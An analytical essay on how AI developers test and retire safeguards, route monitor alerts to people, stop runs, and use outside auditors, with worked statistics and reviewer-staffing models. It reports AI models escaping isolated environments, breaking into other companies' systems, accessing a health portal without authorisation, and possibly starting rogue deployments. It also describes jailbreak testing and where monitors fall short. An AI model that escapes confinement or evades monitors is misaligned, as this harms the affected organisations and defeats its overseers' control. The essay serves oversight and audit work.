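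OpenAI updated its safeguards after UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The test therefore showed that an earlier version had failed, but not whether the update fixed the problem.

### Replaying a known incident

In October 2026 OpenAI described a replay of the Hugging Face incident, in which its models had escaped an isolated test environment that July and broken into another company's systems. In the replay, the expanded monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the recorded escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to the Spanish-language news site Diario TI. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to interrupt the models before they reached outside services, according to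 The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

A replay like this is worth doing because a monitor that misses a known incident needs work. Catching the incident is much weaker evidence that the monitor is effective, because OpenAI's engineers knew what had happened when they expanded the monitoring. The recorded models also couldn't react to the new monitors, and another model might cause harm without showing the same signs. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check.

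Diario TI also reports that OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour weren't running on the original evaluations. The replay's results therefore reflect both switching monitoring on and improving it. OpenAI could separate these effects by replaying the same records with the monitors it had in July. If those monitors also raised an alert within an hour, the original failure was almost entirely due to not running them on the evaluations.

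Engineers can get better evidence by building a monitor from earlier incidents and testing it on later ones they held back. In 2025, Anthropic did something similar with its classifiers. It divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, trained on variations of the first half, and tested on the second. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, although false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Because both halves came from the same red-teaming data, the result is a better guide to attacks soon after the test than to much later ones.

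Catching a new event as it happens is better evidence that monitors work than any replay of an old one. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors took 15 minutes to detect that a model in training had reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The model still escaped, as in the July incident, and one detection doesn't show how many other events the monitors missed. OpenAI also tests the monitors on simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but it published no detection rates with its October account.

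### When a test finds nothing

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, an outside firm called Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking its cybersecurity safeguards. It sent more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

The strength of such a result depends on the hours spent. If testers need *m* hours on average to find a jailbreak, and are equally likely to find it in any hour, the chance that they find nothing in *T* hours is

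e^(−*T*/*m*)

If *m* is 25, the chance of finding nothing in 74 hours is about 5%. The result is therefore good evidence that these testers would need more than 25 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. It can't support a claim of 40 hours, because the testers would still find nothing about 8% of the time if the true average were only 30. As with the rule of three, a test that finds no universal jailbreak supports an average of about a third of the hours spent, so a 40-hour claim needs about 120 hours of testing without finding one.

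Those hours have to come from testers who each work for a long time. All four people who completed Anthropic's 2025 challenge needed at least 33 hours, so ten testers who each gave up after seven would probably have found nothing. In an earlier Anthropic study, 405 invited red-teamers spent over 3,000 hours in total, or about seven hours each on average, without finding a universal jailbreak of comparable quality. Some of them surely worked much longer, and the number who passed 30 hours would be more informative than the total.

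Test results also depend on what counts as a failure. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that its policy permitted the individual requests and that Fable 5.1 had not produced a working exploit by itself. But the testers ended up with a working exploit in four sessions. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these cases, because "no universal jailbreak" alone would have given readers a more favorable picture.

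A company can also check its testers' ability by secretly giving them a version of the safeguard with a known weakness and seeing whether they report it. If they don't, their failure to find a weakness in the real version is very little evidence that it has none.

### Retiring a check

Every test takes money and staff time, so companies have to stop some of them. Anthropic used to review a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses in the later stages of training for conflicts with its published document on how Claude should behave. In October 2026 it said it no longer does this routinely, because the review had found nothing that other reviews weren't already catching. A recent rerun on a sample of training data flagged nothing.

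Duplication is a better reason to retire a check than never having found a problem. But the check is unnecessary only while the others continue, so Anthropic should restore it if one of them is dropped. The rerun was a sensible precaution, but Anthropic gives no sample size and doesn't mention planting known problems to see whether the review would catch them. The review may also never have been meant to catch errors like the misconfigured filters on Anthropic's training data, so the company should record what a retired check covered.

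Before retiring a check, staff can plant 20 problems of the kind it is supposed to find. If the check catches all 20, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 14% of such problems. If the remaining checks also catch all 20, there is a good case for retiring the first one. If the first check misses most of them, its clean record was only weak evidence that there were no problems, and the company needs to repair or replace it.

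Some tests become too easy for newer models. OpenAI has dropped two of its older tests for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model, because recent models do so well on them. Such a test no longer helps to compare models, but it may be worth keeping as a nightly regression test, since it takes few resources to run and a sudden failure would mean that something had broken.

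### A schedule for retesting

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report listed sensible triggers for reconsidering its safeguards. A named executive had to do this before the company launched a significantly different model, put an existing model in a new product or offered a new form of access, such as letting customers train the model further. If the company learned of a meaningful change in the threats or the safeguards, the executive had 30 days to investigate and act. Anthropic would also review the whole argument at least once a year and continually test whether its safeguards worked consistently across products. Yet the gap on its contractor platforms opened in the same month as the report, so the triggers have to cover every route to the model, not only the products.

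The list also relied on someone deciding which changes were meaningful. A company can avoid much of that judgement by running automated tests on every change and reserving people's time for larger events. The deadlines in this suggested schedule are starting points.

| Event | Test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to a safeguard or its settings | Trigger tests on every route, and regression tests that include harmless requests | Before the change goes live |
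| A retrained classifier | Automated red-teaming for one or two days | Before it goes live |
| A different model behind a monitor | Replay of past incidents, plus some that the engineers haven't seen | Before it goes live |
| A new AI model or form of access | Expert red-teaming of the whole system | Before launch |
| A newly reported jailbreak | The same attack on every route and classifier version in use | Within a day |
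| A repair | A retest of the final version by someone who didn't build it | Before closing the case |
| A newly published attack method | Automated red-teaming with the method added | Within two weeks |
| A year without a full review | Expert red-teaming by a new team, and planted problems for every check | Immediately |

A company could weaken its monitoring by replacing the model behind a monitor with a newer one, even if the newer model is more capable. OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two related models, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol.

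Staff should also reassess old findings when the available tools change. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks depends partly on how much an attacker gains over existing tools. Its hypothetical example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Findings can also become more serious, because a jailbreak that extracted only harmless code from last year's model may extract a working attack from this year's. Staff should therefore rerun even minor jailbreaks whenever the model changes.

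## Getting alerts to people who can stop the system

Even a monitor that passes every retest can't prevent harm unless someone acts on its alerts. On Sunday 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot from a supposedly isolated environment. According to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), the first outside reply arrived at 9:50. The monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. Staff stopped the run by hand at 12:34.

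Detection and the first human look therefore took 15 minutes. The other 149 minutes, 91% of the total, passed after a person saw the alert. OpenAI's October account gives slightly longer times, up to 15 minutes for the alert and three more for the reviewer. The delay had little consequence because the model only asked the chatbot for the capital of France and then sent 18 more questions. A model breaking into another company's systems could have done far more in two and a half hours.

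OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company's admission that it didn't, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Perhaps staff thought the alert was less serious than it looked because the run was still going. People who rely on an automatic stop need written instructions for when it fails, and the safest instruction is to stop the run first and investigate afterwards.

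OpenAI already had a similar rule. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company told its teams in August to pause any activity behind a likely critical breach unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The rule covered reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably applied in September. If it did, the run should have stopped by about 10:35, so it ran two hours too long.

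### From a first flag to a page

By October, OpenAI was passing alerts through up to four layers, according to NDTV Profit. The first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, so they raise many false alarms. Next, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in isolation to check the evidence. One type of investigator looks for security incidents that may need someone to step in, and another looks for behaviour that researchers should study.

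For sensitive work, such as training runs, the system also compares the agent's conversation with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to page a person. High-priority pages typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically.

This order saves money because the cheap checks run on nearly everything and the expensive ones run on very little. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

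OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. This catches few extra cases, since if the probes flag 95% of harmful activity, the sample raises the share that reaches the reviewer only to 95.25%. The sample is mainly useful for estimating how much harmful activity the probes miss. If the reviewer finds 10 harmful cases in it, the probes have probably missed about 200. The sample isn't needed for frontier training runs or staff use of the coding agent Codex, because that activity goes straight to the reviewer.

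An alert can also arrive with the wrong priority. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that after the September incident, OpenAI looked for similar cases and found some that its monitors had rated too low. In some of them, the agent had not obtained the information it was seeking, and the system had treated this as a sign that the agent hadn't got out. A severity rating should depend on which boundary an agent crossed, because whether the agent gained anything by crossing it is a matter of luck.

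When OpenAI's monitoring flags an outside customer's conversation, the system pauses it and shows the user what it found, where the product allows it. Business customers can direct alerts to their own security teams, but OpenAI's own reviewers don't routinely receive flagged cases. Alerting the customer makes sense when an agent acts against its user's wishes, because the customer knows what the agent was supposed to do. It doesn't help when the user intends harm, so OpenAI has to rely on other safeguards against misuse.

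### Multiplying the stages

Each stage can lose a real case. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' activity, the first check flags 95% of the harmful cases it sees, a second filter keeps 90% of those, and human reviewers correctly recognise 90% of what reaches them. The share of all harmful cases that someone recognises is then

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.69

The table follows 1,000 harmful cases through the stages.

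| Stage | Share kept | Cases remaining | Cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.90 | 900 | 100 |
| First flag | 0.95 | 855 | 45 |
| Second filter | 0.90 | 770 | 85 |
| Human judgement | 0.90 | 693 | 77 |

If the company published only the 95%, readers would not know that nearly a third of the cases went unrecognised. The table also helps in deciding what to improve. A perfect first flag would raise the total from 69% to 73%, while full coverage would raise it to 77%.

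Coverage of 90% is a plausible assumption. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI put its coverage of internal coding traffic at about 99.9%. But a pilot by METR and Redwood Research found that about 10% of the traffic may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026.

The multiplication is correct only if the company measures each stage on the cases that passed the previous one. Reviewers who recognise 90% of obvious attacks in a training exercise may do much worse with the subtle ones that reach them in practice. A more direct method is to plant simulated attacks on every route and count how many of them reviewers escalate. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of realistic simulated attacks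 that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time from attack to detection.

If staff stop only 80% of the recognised cases before the damage is done, the 69% falls to 55%.

### How many reviewers

Suppose the automated layers send people 120 alerts a day, and each takes 20 minutes to review, for a total of 40 hours of work. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful reading in a shift, the company needs seven shifts a day, or 49 a week. That requires about ten people working five shifts each, plus more to cover holidays and illness.

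With only four shifts a day, the team clears 72 alerts and the backlog grows by 48. After a month, 1,440 alerts are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait 20 days. In practice, reviewers would probably start closing alerts more quickly, and then the 90% figure for human judgement would no longer hold either.

Having enough reviewers for the average day isn't sufficient, because alerts arrive unevenly. In a standard model of queues, if alerts arrive at random and one reviewer takes 20 minutes over each on average, then

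average wait = 20 minutes × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. At 60% the average wait is 30 minutes, at 80% it is 80 minutes, and at 95% it is more than six hours. Several reviewers sharing one queue do better, but the wait still climbs steeply as they approach full occupation. A manager who sees idle reviewers and cuts the team may be removing exactly what makes a 30-minute response possible.

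Covering nights and weekends is expensive because staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. OpenAI doesn't provide this coverage for everything. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that false alarms were so common in October that only alerts about frontier training could page someone at any hour. Alerts about other work paged people only during office hours, and paging was switched off for internal use of Codex.

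If office hours run from nine to five on weekdays, an alert that arrives at a random time waits about 15 hours on average for the office to open. The September alert came on a Sunday and reached a reviewer in three minutes because it concerned a frontier training run. If reviewers were paged only during office hours, it would have waited until Monday morning.

People at these companies seem to have had much less to review than in the example, at least until this summer. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents produced about 1,000 alerts for human review in its first five months, or roughly seven a day, and none at the highest severity. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. At Anthropic, people were reviewing roughly thirty summaries a week.

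Thirty summaries at 20 minutes each would take ten hours. Yet METR found in October that Anthropic's human review ran days behind, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). Some cases surely take much longer than 20 minutes, but with so few summaries, the delay is more likely due to how Anthropic schedules the work than to a shortage of people, and if so, it should be cheap to fix.

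### Blocking at once or reviewing later

A company can avoid the wait by letting software block an action before it takes effect. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day. If an alert takes 30 minutes to reach someone, the agent will have taken about 125 more actions by then. A real-time check prevents that, but if it takes one second per action, it slows each agent by 33 minutes a day. If it also wrongly blocks one action in 1,000, it interrupts each agent needlessly about twice a day. At a company with 5,000 agents, that is 10,000 interruptions a day, and engineers would soon ask for exemptions from the check.

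Later review sends those 10,000 false flags to a second filter without stopping anyone's work, but it can catch a real incident long after it happens. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. OpenAI found out 54 days later, on 11 August, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government.

Companies can use both methods on the same agent. It makes sense to block the few actions that nobody can undo and to review the rest afterwards. Engineers can usually reverse a bad code change an hour later, for example, but they can't recall a secret that an agent has sent to a stranger.

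A middle course is for the software to pause the work until a person decides whether it may continue. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time and prevents a breach that would cost $5 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if more than one alert in 250 is real, so it would be justified even if 99% of alerts were false. If the breach would cost only $50,000, at least two alerts in five would have to be real. Automatic pauses therefore suit the most serious alerts but would be a nuisance for most others.

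In October OpenAI was working on a safeguard of this kind, which would pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. The August rule required someone to decide to stop, so an activity could continue while people were confused or asleep. With the new safeguard, it would continue past the 30 minutes only if someone decided to let it.

### A halt in 35 seconds

OpenAI announced a central stop system called Control Room in November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before generating more output. Once a person or a monitor orders a stop, the software starts refusing that job's requests within 35 seconds. OpenAI says the delay comes from briefly caching permissions to handle the volume of requests, and it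 is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

One advantage of this design is that it doesn't depend on the research job's own code, which researchers change constantly and which may fail to obey a stop command. Another is that it "fails closed", meaning that if Control Room breaks down, every job that depends on it stops. Staff would notice the stoppage within a minute, whereas nobody noticed for eleven months that classifiers were missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms.

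But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. In September, a faster switch would have saved almost no time, because the 149 minutes were spent deciding whether to use it. Control Room would have helped that day only if a monitor had sent the order itself. Days after the incident, the head of New York's city council proposed requiring an off switch in every AI system sold in the city. Infobae objects that OpenAI already had one and was slow to use it, which is a fair criticism of any law that requires a switch without specifying who must use it and when.

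OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. It could publish both figures, along with the results of drills. If staff picked a random job each week, sent a realistic alert to whoever was on call and timed how long the output took to stop, they would measure how long people take to respond as well as the 35 seconds.

### Hazards in the organisation

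Three months before the September incident, safety researchers, including some from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, had described a failure much like it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used methods designed for industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where accidents can happen even when every component works. They used companies' public documents to construct an imaginary AI developer whose staff use a coding agent, gave it a normal set of safeguards and asked what could still go wrong.

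They began with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, which treats published safety frameworks as a design and checks that someone is responsible for every task and hears back about the result. It produced about 50 points that were incomplete or inconsistent. Four duties had no named owner:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries of it
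- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents

The public documents also named someone who could temporarily extend a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could restrict it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have assigned these duties without saying so publicly. Outsiders still have good reason to ask who is responsible, particularly for the risk assessments and summaries, because California's SB 53 requires them. Staff should ask too, because an engineer who sees a critical alert on a Sunday morning needs to know whether he is allowed to stop the run himself and, if not, whom to call.

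The researchers next used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis to map who controls what in the imaginary company and consider how each command could go wrong. They identified one failure in which an order to stop an agent arrives after the agent has done its damage. The alert may have been late, or the person in charge may have understood it at once and then lost time to the company's decision procedure. At OpenAI in September, the decision procedure caused most of the delay.

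Analysts using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method assume that nothing breaks and examine how ordinary habits combine. One finding is that when a company upgrades the model behind its coding agent, the agent's behaviour changes immediately, but the monitor's thresholds remain tuned to the old model. The 95% in the earlier calculation might then be wrong, and nobody would know until someone measured it again.

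A coding agent submits its work with an explanation of what it did and why. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer who reads the explanation will tend to check whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently. They don't measure this effect in people, but METR has seen a similar one in a software monitor. Diario TI reports that in an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. One incident can't establish a general rule, and in other cases the reasoning reveals a bad intention. Still, reviewers could easily record a first opinion of the code before they open the explanation.

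The researchers also describe a slow drift in which exceptions to access rules accumulate, engineers delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the number of reviewers stays the same while the amount of code grows. Each change seems reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure for speed, so they weaken every layer together. If each of the four rates in the earlier example fell by five percentage points, overall detection would drop from 69% to 55%, even though no single decline would look alarming.

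These hazards are possibilities, and Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of them occurs at a real company. Public documents describe how people are supposed to work. Other analysts might have drawn the system differently and found other hazards. The third method also assumes that nobody, including the agent, is trying to defeat the controls. Companies could check for most of these hazards using records they already have, such as the age of each exception and the time from alert to intervention. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summaries of such figures and giving an auditor the full data in confidence.

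### Who can stop a launch

Halting a training run for a day is a much smaller decision than halting a product launch. At OpenAI, executives can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and only the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has authority over those executives.

In 2025 the advisory group's chair had worked at OpenAI for five years, and the group's leaders served one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A spokesperson said that rotation balanced experience with fresh perspectives. A disadvantage is that a leader who opposes the executives over a launch will soon return to an ordinary job under them.

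Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it anonymously. In March 2026 Anthropic published new rules that gave them more ways to report and let them ask informally whether something might be a breach. Being able to ask informally may prove more useful than the extra ways to report, because an engineer who finds an odd setting seldom knows at first whether it breaks any policy.

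The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of Anthropic's board, is further from management. Since April 2026 it has been entitled to regular briefings, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose outside reviewers for risk reports. Neither power lets the Trust stop a launch. It would have to do so through the directors it elects, which would probably take longer than the launch.

People who want to stop something are in a stronger position if the rules require the company to stop. Under its current policy, Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it considers that appropriate, so a worried employee can't point to a rule that requires a pause. Anthropic replaced some of its earlier hard commitments with public goals that it grades itself on, explaining that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous and that one company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements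 alone. Those are real difficulties, but the change also makes it easier for a chief executive to refuse to pause.

OpenAI's framework makes a firmer written commitment. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought the company might already have passed that level. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI had the authority to decide whether the condition had been met.

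### Saying no to an employer

Nearly everyone in these arrangements works for the company or was chosen by it. OpenAI's advisers and executives are on its payroll, as is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the company picked the first trustees. A critic can reasonably doubt that such people will block a launch worth billions of dollars.

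The critic can also cite David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October 2026. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes his view that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that new rules won't help much without a change of culture. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the same week. thezvi writes that the company felt forced to dismiss them, so it may not have been punishing dissent, but the dismissals are unlikely to have encouraged others to speak up.

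OpenAI's two training pauses are evidence on the other side. In August 2026 the company disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold after that. It said the stricter standards had caused significant costs and delays. A company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) said the second pause followed the September incident and lasted until 1 October.

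OpenAI used the second pause to look for other ways a model could get out of its training environment. Teams of AI agents attacked the few services that still had some connection to the internet and found vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then installed software patches and tightened its network restrictions. It also decided not to resume training the model that had got out. People inside the company were evidently able to stop expensive work and keep it stopped long enough to find these vulnerabilities.

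However, both pauses came after a model had escaped. They are good evidence that OpenAI reacts to incidents, but weaker evidence that an adviser who can only warn could delay a launch. OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That decision is better evidence that such an adviser could delay a launch, since the company acted before release.

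Anthropic did not pause in August as OpenAI had. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In October it reported that its models had taken four kinds of unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, including exploiting flaws in other organisations' software, and it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The August assurance, which nobody outside Anthropic's management had to agree with at the time, now looks too confident.

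Companies could rely less on employees' bravery by making a run easier to stop than to restart. Anyone on call could halt it without asking permission or justifying a false alarm, but restarting it would need approval from someone who doesn't report to the team that wants the restart. OpenAI decided alone to restart on 1 October, though the decision may well have been justified.

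## Review by outside assessors, auditors and regulators

OpenAI may have been right to resume training on 1 October, but hardly anyone outside the company could check. Outsiders can try to verify a safeguard by reading the developer's argument that it is good enough, testing it independently, or inspecting records to see whether staff followed the company's procedures. These methods reveal different faults. Two of the three, for example, would probably have missed that Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for eleven months on contractor platforms.

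### Reading, testing and inspecting

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts its member companies' use of outsiders by purpose. In "confirmation", outsiders check what the developer has already done. They may rerun its tests, judge whether the tests measure the right thing, or review the reasoning that led from the evidence to the decision to launch. In "robustness" work, they apply their own methods, which can include attacking the safeguards. In "supplementation", they provide expertise the developer lacks, such as a biologist's knowledge of which laboratory steps are hardest. Supplementation can greatly improve a safeguard, but it isn't a check on the developer, because the outsider is in effect working on the developer's team.

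To review a safety argument, outsiders mainly need documents that set out its claims, evidence, assumptions and launch thresholds. From these, they can spot a developer treating a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety, or assuming without reason that attackers are unskilled. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from what is running. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left contractors out of its account of exemptions, and readers had no reason to suspect the omission.

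The access an assessor needs depends on the test. Repeating a developer's test requires nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. An assessor who wants to attack the safeguards realistically needs the model as customers get it. But testers who attacked Claude through Anthropic's public service would have encountered a working classifier and learned nothing about the contractor platforms.

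Inspection was the method most likely to find the gap, but the Forum's report leaves it out, along with auditing and legal compliance in general. An inspector who compared traffic with classifier verdicts on every route would have seen that the contractor platforms had no verdicts, provided the list of routes came from server records and not from Anthropic's own incomplete list.

Auditors usually inspect a sample, which is better for detecting habitual mistakes than single ones. Suppose a company changes its safeguard settings 2,000 times a year and requires a trigger test after each change. An auditor picks 60 changes at random and finds a test record for every one. By the rule of three, staff could still have skipped the test for about 5% of the changes, or 100 in the year. A single wrong setting caused Anthropic's gap. The auditor should therefore use a program to match all 2,000 changes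 against the test log, and sample only for questions that need judgement, such as whether staff properly investigated failed tests.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how much it could have found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The table summarises the levels.

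| Level | Duration | Access | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with classifiers on and off, and a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice, and undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside several systems, safety cases, decision records, past incidents and staff interviews | Whether staff followed procedures in the areas examined, and whether the company reported only its best results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and long-running concealment |
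| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | Most concealment, and changes that make earlier findings out of date | Deception sophisticated enough to corrupt the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

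A high level means that the auditors are confident in their conclusions, whether favorable or not. For example, auditors could conclude with high confidence in an AAL-3 audit that a company's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. They estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. Cost is a weak excuse for avoiding AAL-2, since $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue even for a company that brings in $500 million.

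An AAL-1 audit of Claude would have missed the gap on the contractor platforms, because its auditors examine one system and take most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for cases where auditors correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled and readers assume the same of everything else. An AAL-2 audit would have found the gap only if the auditors had sampled those platforms. An AAL-3 audit probably would have found it, but years of continuous outside oversight are an expensive way to find a wrong setting. A cheaper approach would be for the company to run nightly traffic counts and for an AAL-2 auditor to confirm that the counts cover every route and that staff follow up on discrepancies.

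Audits go out of date, just as launch tests do. At the rate Anthropic replaced its biological classifiers in 2026, a three-month audit could begin with one version and end two versions later. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. They propose reviewing things that change slowly, like company culture, once or twice a year and using software to monitor settings continuously.

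Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if audits became standard. The recommendations on how much auditing to buy therefore deserve close scrutiny. Their interest matters less for the table, which mostly lists the limits of audits.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much an outsider can learn from reading. The section METR reviewed argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

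METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" couldn't show that the risk was very low.

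Five of the 16 employees initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard. The procedure was still lopsided, because asking only the worried employees to think again can only lower the apparent risk.

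METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of science. This was a sensible basis for a judgement in May, but some of the evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, so it can't show that the original decision was well supported.

The review had little immediate effect. In its updated version, METR withdrew one significant objection and one minor one because it expected Anthropic to make clear that one employee hadn't answered. The verdict stayed the same. METR also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "below 1%".

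Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review or veto its publication, but it did neither. METR could disclose any redactions and say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so the public could have noticed a veto. The limits on the review's scope mattered more. METR did not examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons, although the classifiers were still off on the contractor platforms when METR began work on 6 March. The review also excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by the time METR published.

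METR returned to the subject in the autumn with much better access. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also read the public and private versions of the August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". In May METR had criticised the evidence but accepted the conclusion, and it could hardly have judged the public account misleading in November without the internal data.

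However, readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment. METR acknowledges that these included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### A month at four companies

Most outside assessments examine one model shortly before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* instead examined four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, between 16 February and 16 March. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside them could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but not one that would hold up well against security measures and monitoring.

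Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. Because METR didn't tie the work to a product launch, it could examine models that no customer had used. It tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

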